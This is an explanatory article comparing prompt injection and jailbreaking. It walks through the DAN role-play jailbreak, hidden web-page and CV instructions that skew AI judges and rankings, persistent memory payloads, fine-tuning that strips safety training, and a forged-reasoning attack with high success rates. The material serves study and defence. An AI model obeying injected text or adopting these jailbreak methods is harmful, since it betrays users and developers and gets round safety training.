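# Prompt injection and jailbreaking: how they differ, and how injected text skews scores, rankings and retrieved answers

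## What do "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" mean?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two kinds of attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on the software built around them. In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source enters a model's input and changes what the application does, against the intent of its developer or user. In a jailbreak, someone gets a model to produce output or take actions that its safety rules forbid, by whatever means. The two overlap, and people who work with these systems have confused the terms almost since both came into use in 2022.

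Prompt injection and jailbreaking can both work through ordinary text, without a stolen password or access to the model's code. This section therefore starts with the text that reaches a model.

### How an application assembles its prompt

A language model continues the text it is given. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is all the text it has available when it produces the next tokens. The prompt is the text an application sends to the model, and a developer mostly has to describe the model's job there.

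A translation app is about the simplest case. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about these attacks since 2022, used one as his example in a late-2023 interview with the analyst firm RedMonk. The developer writes a fixed sentence asking for a translation from English into French. A user types something, say a remark about a dog. The app glues the second piece of text onto the first and sends the result:

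> Translate the following text from English to French: My dog likes the garden.

The model continues with a French sentence about a dog, which is all the product does. The developer's words and the user's words are both plain English, one after the other in the same string.

A chat application keeps a list of messages and labels each with a role. "System" marks the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), "user" marks what the person types, and "assistant" marks the model's replies. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models, explains that software turns this list into a single sequence of tokens before the model runs, usually with special markers between messages. In one of the guide's examples, the system message calls for answers in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model receives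 both messages as one run of text, with a marker before each to show its role.

Tools add more text to the same sequence. In OpenAI's (2025) published example of the format for its gpt-oss models, the input opens with a system message containing general facts such as the date. The developer message, OpenAI's name for what most people call the system prompt, comes next and contains an instruction to use a friendly tone and a list of functions the model may call. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a call to a weather function. The application runs the function, adds the result (20 degrees and sunny) to the end as another message, and sends the whole sequence back to the model, which writes the answer.

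When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks them by role, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. So the model should follow a conflicting instruction from any higher role over one hidden in the weather report. How reliably it does so depends on the model's behavior, because the software doesn't enforce the ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt.

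Many applications now put far more outside text into the prompt than a weather report. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the application fetches documents that seem relevant to a question and has the model write its answer from them. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools to search the web, read email or run code, and each result goes back into the context window. An AI judge is a model that scores, compares or approves work such as essays, papers, job applications or adverts. All of these systems read material by strangers, some of whom have an interest in the outcome.

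### Refusals and jailbreaks

After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including text nobody wants continued, so developers train it further. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many developers also run separate filters on the model's input and output. *Jailbroken* (2023), a paper on why safety training fails, describes the aim of both measures as limiting a model to a "safe" subset of what it can do. A user who asks for bomb-making instructions, for example, gets a refusal.

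*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines jailbreak prompts as prompts that people design to bypass a model's built-in safeguards and draw out harmful content that the vendor's usage policy forbids. This definition depends on the model having safeguards. Dolly, an open model tested in the paper, had hardly any, since it answered forbidden questions about 86% of the time without a jailbreak prompt.

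The term "jailbreaking" came from phones, and Vice in February 2023 compared the practice to jailbreaking an iPhone so that it will run apps Apple has not approved. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by that evening users had found several ways around its refusals. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected them. A Reddit user posted the first guide to "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", on 15 December, according to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*.

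In the DAN role-play, the user asked ChatGPT to answer as a different AI model that OpenAI's rules did not bind. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) reported that ChatGPT normally declined to give an opinion of Hitler, but gave one when a 22-year-old student had it answer as DAN. Version 5.0, from early February 2023, added a game in which the character started with 35 points, lost four for every refusal and ceased to exist at zero. Users kept rewriting the prompts as OpenAI blocked them. When Vice tried DAN, the character declined to say the worst word in its vocabulary.

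Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawn from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. The researchers combined them with questions from 13 forbidden areas and tested them on six models. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The five most effective prompts scored 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

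Those models have long been superseded, but the results show how much an attack success rate depends on which prompts are tested. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rate of about 71% of the collected prompts fell below 0.1. The most effective prompts still had a rate of 0.477, which went back up to 0.857 when the researchers changed a tenth of the words. A low success rate for older prompts may only mean that the vendor has already seen them.

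### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

A user of the translation app might type, instead of a sentence to translate, that they have changed their mind and would like a poem about a pirate. The app adds this to its instruction as usual, and the model may well write the poem. Willison gives this example in the RedMonk interview. It is a direct injection because the person using the app supplied the text. The request for a poem is the payload, the part of the text that states the effect the attacker wants.

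A stranger has made the developer's translator write a pirate poem instead of translating. That is a failure even though the poem breaks no safety rule and any chatbot would write one on request.

In an indirect injection, the text sits in material that the application reads, such as a web page, an email, a document or a tool result. In Willison's harmless example, people had begun adding a line to their online biographies that asked any AI reading it to always mention that they are experts in time travel. When somebody later asks a chatbot with web search who one of these people is, the chatbot fetches the biography and includes the time travel in its answer. The user sees what looks like a normal reply, with no sign that a third party influenced it.

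The time travel joke was harmless, but the same technique can be used for gain. Willison imagined a shop's page with hidden text telling any AI that compares tents to list that shop's tent first. David C describes a recruiter's system in which a model scores CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. In both cases the application appears to do its usual task but produces a skewed output, here a shifted ranking or score. In an October 2025 statement on OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said an attacker may want something as simple as biasing the agent's opinion while shopping, or something as serious as having it fetch and leak private data. Willison (2025) quotes the statement in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog.

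### The name and the SQL analogy

The attack was known before it was called prompt injection. On 3 May 2022 the AI safety start-up Preamble privately told OpenAI that typed commands could override the task a developer had set for its language model, GPT-3. Preamble made the exchange public that September in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Its founder recalls in Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* that he first called the flaw "command injection" in a patent application. An outside account, Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), also reports that Jon Cefalu disclosed the flaw privately in May and Riley Goodside released it publicly in September.

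Goodside's demonstration used a translation prompt much like the one above. Where the text to translate belonged, he put a sentence telling the model to ignore its directions and produce a taunt, and GPT-3 did. He then added a warning to the developer's part of the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must keep translating, but GPT-3 produced the taunt again.

The next day, 12 September 2022, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He has since made clear that he coined the term but did not discover the flaw.

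He took the name from SQL injection, a well-known weakness in websites. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a carelessly written program builds its query by joining strings. For example, it may insert whatever name a visitor typed into a request for that user's record. A malicious visitor types a name that contains a closing quotation mark followed by a command to delete the table. Nothing in the query marks where the programmer's text ends and the visitor's begins, so the database runs the command. The translation app joins strings in the same way, so the analogy is a good description of how the vulnerability arises.

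The comparison with SQL injection is less useful for finding a fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection cleanly. The program sends the query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar, with instructions and data going to the model through separate channels. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current model designs.

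David C thinks the comparison has become dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

On 15 September 2022, Twitter users tried the technique on a bot run by Remoteli.io, a remote jobs site, which used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. Hundreds of people joined in and the bot shut down, according to an Ars Technica report archived in the AI Incident Database. In examples Willison kept, one user got the bot to recite its instructions, which were to respond positively about remote work and to say "we". Another got it to say it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

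### The origin of indirect injection

All of these attackers typed their text into the system themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an attack that doesn't require this, which they named indirect prompt injection. Anyone able to place text where a model would later read it could remotely affect other people's sessions. They wrote that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions".

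They tested the idea on mock assistants built on OpenAI's models. These could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes, but every tool returned prepared content and none connected to a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. Its sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, and the researchers put instructions in parts of their own pages that a browser does not display.

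The instructions steered the model, and in most cases their effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat summarized search results falsely and slanted its political answers to suit a described persona. One of the milder payloads made a mock assistant save part of the attack in its notes and then talk like a pirate. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, when it began talking like a pirate again.

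These demonstrations used screenshots and transcripts to show that the attack was possible on a real product, but they didn't measure how often it would work. For code-completion tools, the researchers reported that their injections became much less effective inside larger programs.

### Why one attack can be both

Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way an application combines trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model; maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, wrote that he had always considered jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection until an argument on X changed his mind.

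Part of the trouble is that "prompt injection" names a method, a way for text to get in and take effect, while "jailbreak" names a result, so one attack can be both. The pirate poem is an injection but not a jailbreak. A DAN prompt that somebody types into ChatGPT is a jailbreak, and most people would not call it an injection, though it fits some definitions.

A footnote in the paper by Greshake and colleagues describes an attack on Bing Chat that was an indirect prompt injection in how it reached the model and a jailbreak in what it achieved. When a user typed a jailbreak prompt into the chat, the system ended the session. When such a prompt was in material the model was reading, the model followed it. A filter still deleted the most blatant answers as they appeared on screen, but the model stayed in its unrestricted character for later questions.

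## Is a jailbreak a kind of prompt injection?

If "prompt injection" refers to how an attack enters a system and "jailbreak" refers to the attack's result, neither is a kind of the other. But some people count every jailbreak as an injection, and others treat the two as consecutive steps of a single attack. The choice of definition affects which attacks a company tests for and what protection it expects when it buys a filter.

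Five cases help to tell the views apart:

- (a) A user chats with a bare model, meaning one with no developer's instructions in front of it, and uses a role-play to get content that its safety rules forbid.
- (b) Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant send one of its user's private emails to the attacker.
- (c) A hidden line in a job application makes an AI judge give the application a higher score.
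- (d) Someone plants a web page that states a false claim but contains no instruction, and a system that answers from retrieved documents repeats the claim.
- (e) Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant produce content that its safety rules forbid.

Sorted by method and by result, they fill all four cells of a table:

| | Jailbreak | Not a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection** | (e) | (b), (c) |
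| **Not a prompt injection** | (a) | (d) |

The Bing Chat attack that Greshake and colleagues mention in a footnote belongs with (e). Case (d) is debatable, but it goes in the bottom right because the page contains no instructions for the model.

### Willison's test: did anyone join trusted and untrusted text?

*Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) offers a test that doesn't require judging anyone's motives. An attack is prompt injection only if an application joins text its developer trusts with text from somebody else. The comparison with SQL injection depends on that joining. In case (a), the user writes all the text the bare model receives, so the attack is only a jailbreak. Cases (b), (c) and (e) all meet this condition.

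Willison also distinguished the two by the harm they can do. The usual harm from a jailbreak, he wrote, is an embarrassing screenshot. In theory a jailbroken model might help someone commit a crime they couldn't otherwise manage, such as making napalm, but he had not heard of a real example. The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. An injection might only make a translation app talk like a pirate, but it might also make an assistant with access to email send a stranger the latest sales figures.

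Stakes are probably a poor basis for the distinction, because Willison was describing the models of March 2024, and jailbreaks matter more as models become able to give more dangerous help. The test about joined text doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

Willison accepted that the two attacks can overlap. "Sometimes you can jailbreak a model using prompt injection," he wrote, because many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where a user's text can override them. His example was ChatGPT's integration with the image generator DALL-E 3, which at the time had a long list of written restrictions on what to draw. So on his view, none of the table's four cells is empty.

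Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-hacking competition HackAPrompt, used to count jailbreaks as prompt injections. He had found no agreed definitions when he wrote the competition's paper, so he followed what he took to be the consensus. An argument on X changed his mind. It began when Goodside posted an attack that used invisible text, and a user called Pliny the Prompter asked whether it was prompt injection at all. Willison replied with his distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking, and Greshake made a diagram of it.

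Schulhoff now describes injection as overriding a developer's instructions with untrusted input, and jailbreaking as coercing a model "without any developer instructions" into unintended outputs. Read strictly, these definitions rule out any attack that is both, including (e), where the assistant has a developer's instructions. They also fit his own examples badly. One is a DAN prompt in ChatGPT, which comes with instructions from OpenAI. In another, which he classes as injection, a visitor to a book-recommendation site tells the model to threaten the president. If the model is also trained to refuse to make threats, the visitor has to get past both the developer's prompt and that training. Willison's version fits this case better because it allows an attack to be both.

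### The subset view

There is a reasonable case for calling a jailbreak a type of prompt injection. Pillar Security, which sells AI security tools, points out that two widely used references already do so: the risk list from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE. Pillar sees some logic in this, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input and a single heading keeps classification simple.

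Broad definitions of injection also make it easier to count jailbreaks as injection. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, trace one such definition to Liu and colleagues, who count an attack as injection when a data input contains a prompt. Several test suites have adopted this definition. Because the data input can be a user's own message, the definition can easily be extended to a jailbreak that the user types.

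A better argument for treating jailbreaks as a subset of prompt injection is based on authority. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, summarises vendors' documents as a ranking of the text and rules that steer a model. The ranking resembles OpenAI's order of roles, but it puts the model maker's hard rules and safety training above everything else and gives web pages, retrieved documents and tool results no authority. If an injection is any case of lower-ranked text overriding a higher-ranked rule, then a jailbreak is an injection that overrides a rule of the highest rank. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this conclusion only by defining injection as the violation of rules below the top rank.

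On the subset view, (a) moves up to join (e), and the bottom-left cell is empty. But developers build safety training into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than putting it in the context window as text. In (a), the user's words aren't joined to any trusted text, so the comparison with SQL injection doesn't hold. The word "injection" also becomes less informative, because hearing that someone "injected" a model would no longer suggest that an application had mixed text from different sources.

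*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, places jailbreaks in a broader category, as a form of "prompt manipulation" aimed at evading safety policy. It separates the hazard (the category of harm, such as violent crime) from the attack (the mechanism that brings it about). It lists instruction override, the typical move in an injection, as a mechanism of jailbreaking, alongside role-play and encoding. This nearly reverses the view that jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection.

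### Entry first, then privilege

Security analysts often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a sequence of stages that a defender can try to interrupt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on language models into seven such stages. The first is initial access, through prompt injection, and the second is privilege escalation, through jailbreaking. The other five are, in order, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, spreading to other systems or users, and the attacker's objective, such as stealing data or making a payment.

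In this scheme, injection begins when the attacker plants the text and ends once the text is in the application's context window. There may be no harm by then, because the model may refuse. Jailbreaking is how the attacker gets past the refusal, and the scheme treats it as privilege escalation. In ordinary computing, that term means an intruder with a normal account gains an administrator's powers. Models have no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues use "privilege" to mean a model's willingness to do things it can do but normally refuses to do.

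Case (e) goes through both stages, but in (b) and (c) the attacker may not need the second. Brodt and colleagues write that access alone may be enough if the injected text asks for something the model would do under benign conditions. Sending emails and awarding scores are ordinary tasks for these systems.

Case (a) is awkward for them because they recognise direct injection, which requires only access to the input box. A user who types a role-play prompt has put hostile text into the context and then got past a refusal, which looks like both stages. If a bare model counts as an application, the kill chain leaves the same cell empty as the subset view does, but because the jailbreak follows the injection, not because it is a type of injection.

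The scheme is useful for (e) because it shows a defender two separate chances to stop the attack. But it counts the injection stage as complete even if the model reads a hidden line and ignores it, whereas most people would say the injection had failed. Anyone comparing success rates would need to know which meaning each study used. The paper also blurs the two stages by describing an instruction to ignore previous instructions as both an early form of direct injection and an early jailbreaking technique. Brodt and colleagues concede that the boundaries are not always sharp, and offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

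### Method on one axis, goal on the other

Damianakis and Psounis think an attack counts as a prompt injection because of how it works, and as a jailbreak because of what the attacker wants and whose rules stand in the way. They write that "the two overlap, but neither contains the other."

Their formal definition shows why. They write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data, such as web pages, documents and tool results. The model should obey s and u and treat d as material to work on. An attacker writes a text x and gets it into u (a direct injection) or into some part of d (an indirect one). The model produces a response R, and a judge decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the application's policy. The attacker looks for the text that makes this most likely:

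> Maximise Pr[Judge(R, O) = true] over all texts x of a given length.

The formula allows any objective O, such as a leaked email, a better score or instructions for a weapon. The definition does limit where x goes, and it requires x to override an s or a u there. A jailbreak is instead defined by its objective, which is to get the model to produce, by any method, content that its maker trained it to refuse.

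Damianakis and Psounis give three examples of injections that break only the application's rules: extracting a secret system prompt, making a support bot recommend a competitor, and making a translation tool write code. In the "grandma" trick, the user asks for a dead grandmother's bedtime story containing forbidden information. When the model has no system prompt, this is a jailbreak but not an injection.

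They also had to apply the distinction when they merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions. They left out benchmarks that consist of harmful requests with no application rules to override. They kept tricks that began in jailbreak research, such as giving the model a persona, where attackers had reused them in injections. The collection therefore excludes the prompts in case (a) and includes those in case (e), even if the wording is much the same.

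This account leaves all four cells occupied, as Willison's does, and it explains the overlap better.

### Three harder cases

Siu and colleagues discuss a customer service agent whose developer has told it never to reveal how the company sets its prices. A logged-in customer tells it to disregard its instructions and explain the pricing. Siu and colleagues call this a direct injection, not a jailbreak, because an internal auditor could legitimately ask the same question. A request for instructions for weaponising anthrax is different, because the agent should refuse it whoever asks. The pricing request is also an injection under Willison's test and PIAtlas.

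Brodt and colleagues would have to call it a jailbreak when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into discussing football, because their "privilege" covers things the system prompt forbids as well as things the model refuses because of its training. This stretches the word "jailbreak" a long way. But they are right that the location of a rule doesn't settle what kind of rule it is. If the shop's prompt told the bot never to advise children on dieting, overriding that would break a safety rule, and "jailbreak" would be a fair description. It seems better to classify an attack by the purpose of the rule it breaks than by where the developer wrote the rule.

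A model can be jailbroken even if it has no system prompt. Willison noted that Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was still very resistant to harmful requests without one. But by his test, and by that of Damianakis and Psounis, an attack on such a model isn't prompt injection as long as the user supplies all the text. If a user sends the same grandmother story to a support bot whose developer has told it to discuss only deliveries, and the bot complies, the user has overridden the developer as well as the safety training, and the attack is both a jailbreak and an injection. The label depends on text that the user often can't see, so an outsider who tests a commercial chatbot may not be able to tell whether a jailbreak was also an injection.

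The view that all jailbreaks are prompt injections is hardest to defend when someone jailbreaks a model by changing its weights. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects several results on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. One group removed a model's safety training for under $200. Another needed 100 malicious examples and about an hour on a single graphics processor. In a third experiment, ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. After such fine-tuning, a user can ask for what they want without a clever prompt, so it would be strange to call this prompt injection. Anyone who holds the view must either deny that this is a jailbreak or accept that some jailbreaks aren't injections.

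Usage favours a definition of jailbreaking that isn't limited to prompts. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak attacks, treats the prompt as only one of several levels at which an attacker can work, and includes tampering through fine-tuning. But tests don't always follow this usage. The MLCommons benchmark gives a system a plain harmful request, then an adversarial version of it, and measures how much worse the system's safety behaviour becomes. A model that has lost its safety training would fail on the plain request, so its behaviour could get little worse and it might show hardly any weakness to jailbreaks by that measure.

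### When a jailbreak is "one outcome" of an injection

In case (e), the jailbreak is one outcome of an injection, because hidden text in the assistant's input led it to produce forbidden content. An attacker could instead have used hidden text to obtain a private email or a better score. An organisation that lists what an injection might do to its product should therefore include jailbreaks.

The phrase is wrong if it suggests that every jailbreak comes from an injection, since (a) and the altered weights don't. It can also get the order of events wrong. In a longer attack of the kind Brodt and colleagues describe, the attacker breaks down the model's refusals in order to steal something later, so the jailbreak is a step towards the outcome, which is the theft.

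Jailbreaking techniques can also help an injection succeed. Willison pointed to a 2023 method that automatically searches for text strings that defeat a model's safety training. He thought the same method could break defences against injection, especially those that use another AI model to detect the attack.

### Does the attacker's objective settle it?

Several papers from 2026 try to separate the two attacks by what the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues say the critical distinction "lies in the objective", since injection hijacks a system's task or goal, while jailbreaking gets past safety guardrails to produce content that breaks policy. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, likewise write that different objectives drive the two. But like Willison, they define injection by method, as an attack that exploits "the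 concatenation of trusted and untrusted content".

Defining an attack by its objective works well for jailbreaks but badly for injections. The attacker in (e) may want exactly what the user in (a) wants and differ only in the route. An injection can also happen without an attacker. In 2024 a developer built a chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of Willison's software projects. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because it had retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt that instructed a model to pretend to be one. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. The application failed in the same way as it would have under attack, although nobody had any objective.

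Objectives do matter for measuring success. Hofer and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's chosen action, which they verify by checking, for example, whether the email was sent. The MLCommons test measures whether the model's response breaks a safety standard, so an agent could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Siu and colleagues use authorisation as well as objectives. They define a jailbreak as an authenticated user (one whose identity the system has confirmed) asking for something outside the permitted objectives. This covers (a) if the user has logged in. In (e), however, the user asked for something innocent and the forbidden request came from a web page. Read literally, the definition makes this an indirect injection and not a jailbreak, so the "both" cell is empty even though the assistant still produces the forbidden content.

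Their definition of indirect injection is also hard to apply to skewed outputs. It requires that the agent follow an instruction from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action not serve the user's task. The second condition excludes harmless instructions, such as the oven temperature in a recipe that the user asked the agent to follow. But in (c) the employer asked for a score and the AI judge gives one. Whether that serves the task depends on whether the task was to give a deserved score or just any score.

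One of the paper's own examples has the same problem. A recipe site tells a shopping agent which payment method to use. The paper calls this a security violation and accepts that the purchase serves the user's task, but under its formal rule, no action that serves the task is a violation.

A few months later, Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, gave a simpler definition without the second condition. An indirect injection occurs when external content leads the agent to act on a command that didn't come from an authenticated source. This definition covers (c) and the payment method. Taken literally, it may also cover the oven temperature.

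### What goes wrong when people mix up the terms

Most directly, confusing the two terms can lead people to buy the wrong protection. Willison imagined a vendor that trains a "prompt injection" detector on jailbreaks. The detector blocks a prompt asking the model to play a grandmother who used to read out napalm recipes, but it lets through a request to search someone's email for sales figures and forward them. The second request is harmless in itself and is an attack only because it arrived in an email from a stranger. Pillar Security complains that product pages still promise protection from prompt injection without saying whether they mean jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection or some mixture.

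In their later paper, Siu and colleagues checked how often this problem could arise in two test suites for AI agents, AgentDojo and WASP. For each of the 45 injection tasks, one author tried to think of a routine situation in which a real user might ask for the same thing, and succeeded every time. For example, an attacker might want an outsider added to a software project as an owner, but a company might do the same when bringing in a new technical lead. This is enough to show that a filter which looks only for harmful requests would have little basis for detecting these attacks, though one author's sense of what is plausible isn't strong evidence about real workplaces.

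The opposite mistake is to check only where a request came from. That could stop (b), since a web page has no right to give orders, but not (a), where the request comes from the user, who does have that right. Test results can also mislead, because an agent that resists jailbreaks may still be open to direct injection, as Siu and colleagues point out. The developer's instructions to the agent often concern ordinary business matters that safety training never covered.

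Injection matters even to people who want a model without safety filters, since they still don't want it to forward their password reset emails to a stranger. But confusing injection with jailbreaking also leads some of them to dismiss it. Willison had met people who wanted unfiltered models after seeing filters block innocent questions, such as how to kill a process on a server. They took protection against injection to be more of the same censorship and lost interest.

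Finally, the two attacks often differ in whom they harm. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on tricking coding assistants into writing insecure code, observes that in a jailbreak the attacker is the user and it is often unclear who the victim is. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim. A company that suspends accounts whenever its model produces forbidden content would suspend the attacker in (a), but in (e) it would suspend someone who had only asked the assistant to read a web page.

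## Do the two attacks exploit the same weakness in the model?

The two attacks exploit weaknesses that are only partly the same. Both work because a language model learns its rules from examples and no separate mechanism enforces them. But an injection usually exploits the model's limited ability to tell where a piece of text came from, while a jailbreak exploits gaps in its refusal training. The two weaknesses overlap in jailbreaks where the user passes off their text as coming from a source with more authority.

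### Why a model obeys text it should only read

When an assistant fetches a web page to summarise it, the page joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the model's earlier reasoning in the context window. The model receives all of it as "a single continuous stream of tokens", as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put it in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. In a plain-language write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues write that people can tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two arrive by different routes, whereas everything reaches a model by the same route.

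The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, where each token can take in information from the tokens before it. No token carries a permission that the software checks before letting it influence the answer. An operating system, by comparison, keeps a record of which files a program may change and blocks changes to the rest.

The model does have role markers, which providers usually stop users from forging. If somebody types a marker into a chat, for example, the software can split it into ordinary tokens. But the model's response to a real marker is learned. In 2020, people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts to GPT-3 because it had seen dialogues in that layout and would continue with an answer. ChatGPT turned these labels into markers that software inserts, and developers later added others for tool results and the model's reasoning.

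Training then gives the markers more meaning. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that this happens even with data that nobody designed for the purpose. In chat and agent logs, the assistant almost always obeys the system prompt, so a model trained on them learns to do the same.

In such data, though, several clues to a text's source coincide. A user's message has a user marker and reads like a request, while a system prompt has a system marker and comes first. A model can do well in training by relying on any of these clues, without relying on the marker, which is the one an attacker can't easily fake. The clues conflict when a web page contains a sentence that reads like a user's request but has no user marker.

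Models differ a great deal in how much weight they give the marker. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in plain prose or in JSON, a structured data format. All eight followed the instructions more than 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When one instruction was in the system prompt and the other was in the user's message, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across the models. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest. It gave an instruction less weight when it was in the system prompt than when both instructions were in the user's message.

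### Injection as a substitution

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave a simple formal statement of the attack. An application has an instruction *s* and some data *x*. It joins them, which the symbol ⊕ denotes, and gives the result to a model *f*:

> normal output = f(s ⊕ x)

In their example, *s* asks whether a job applicant has at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and calls for a yes or a no. The data *x* is the text of the applicant's CV. The attacker controls only the data, and replaces *x* with *x′*. In the simplest version, *x′* consists of the original CV, an instruction *sₑ* of the attacker's own, and any data *xₑ* which that instruction needs:

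> x′ = x ⊕ sₑ ⊕ xₑ
>
> output under attack = f(s ⊕ x′)

Here *sₑ* is an instruction to print something and *xₑ* is the word "yes". The attack succeeds if the application carries out the attacker's task instead of its own. More complex versions put extra text before *sₑ*, such as a fake answer that makes the application's task look finished.

As with SQL injection, the joined string doesn't show where *s* ends. Real applications put markers between the parts, but these help only as far as training has made the model treat them as boundaries.

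*Jailbroken* defines a jailbreak in similar notation. *P* is a prompt requesting something the model is trained to refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt *P′* and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to *P*. This definition does not separate *s* from *x*. An injection replaces the application's task with another, whereas a jailbreak keeps the attacker's request and changes its presentation until the model answers.

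### Measuring which role a model assigns to text

An injection might succeed because the model misidentifies the source of the text, or because it identifies the source correctly and follows the injected instructions anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues built "role probes", simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token).

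For each model, they wrapped 250 passages of web text in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, tool result, the model's reasoning and its final answer. The five copies of a passage differed only in their markers, so the probe had to learn from the markers' effect on the activations. It could then estimate the probability that the model was representing any given token as belonging to each role. The researchers call the probability for reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the working that many models write before they answer. They call the probability for the user role "Userness".

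They first tried the probes on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, and all other text scored close to zero. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed every marker. When they put the whole conversation inside user markers, it scored 85%, with a Userness of only 2%. The probe was responding to the style of the writing, even though it had learned from markers alone.

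The same thing happened with 200 conversations and four open models. When the researchers placed real users' text under the tool marker, roughly as in an indirect injection, its average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%. Position also affects role scores, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Unmarked text at the start of the sequence scored almost 100% for the system role, while a genuine system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

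### Forged reasoning and destyling

To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues devised an attack called CoT Forgery. A second model writes a passage that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. The attacker sends the request and the passage in one ordinary user message.

The forgeries were tested on six OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5) using the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time on the first three models and between 17% and 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models.

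The forgeries' success depended much more on their style than on the quality of their argument. Forgeries with absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. "Destyling" the forgeries, which means having a model rewrite them in normal prose, cut the average attack success rate across the six models from 61% to 10%. The rewrites kept the argument but removed the clipped syntax and stock phrases typical of the target's reasoning.

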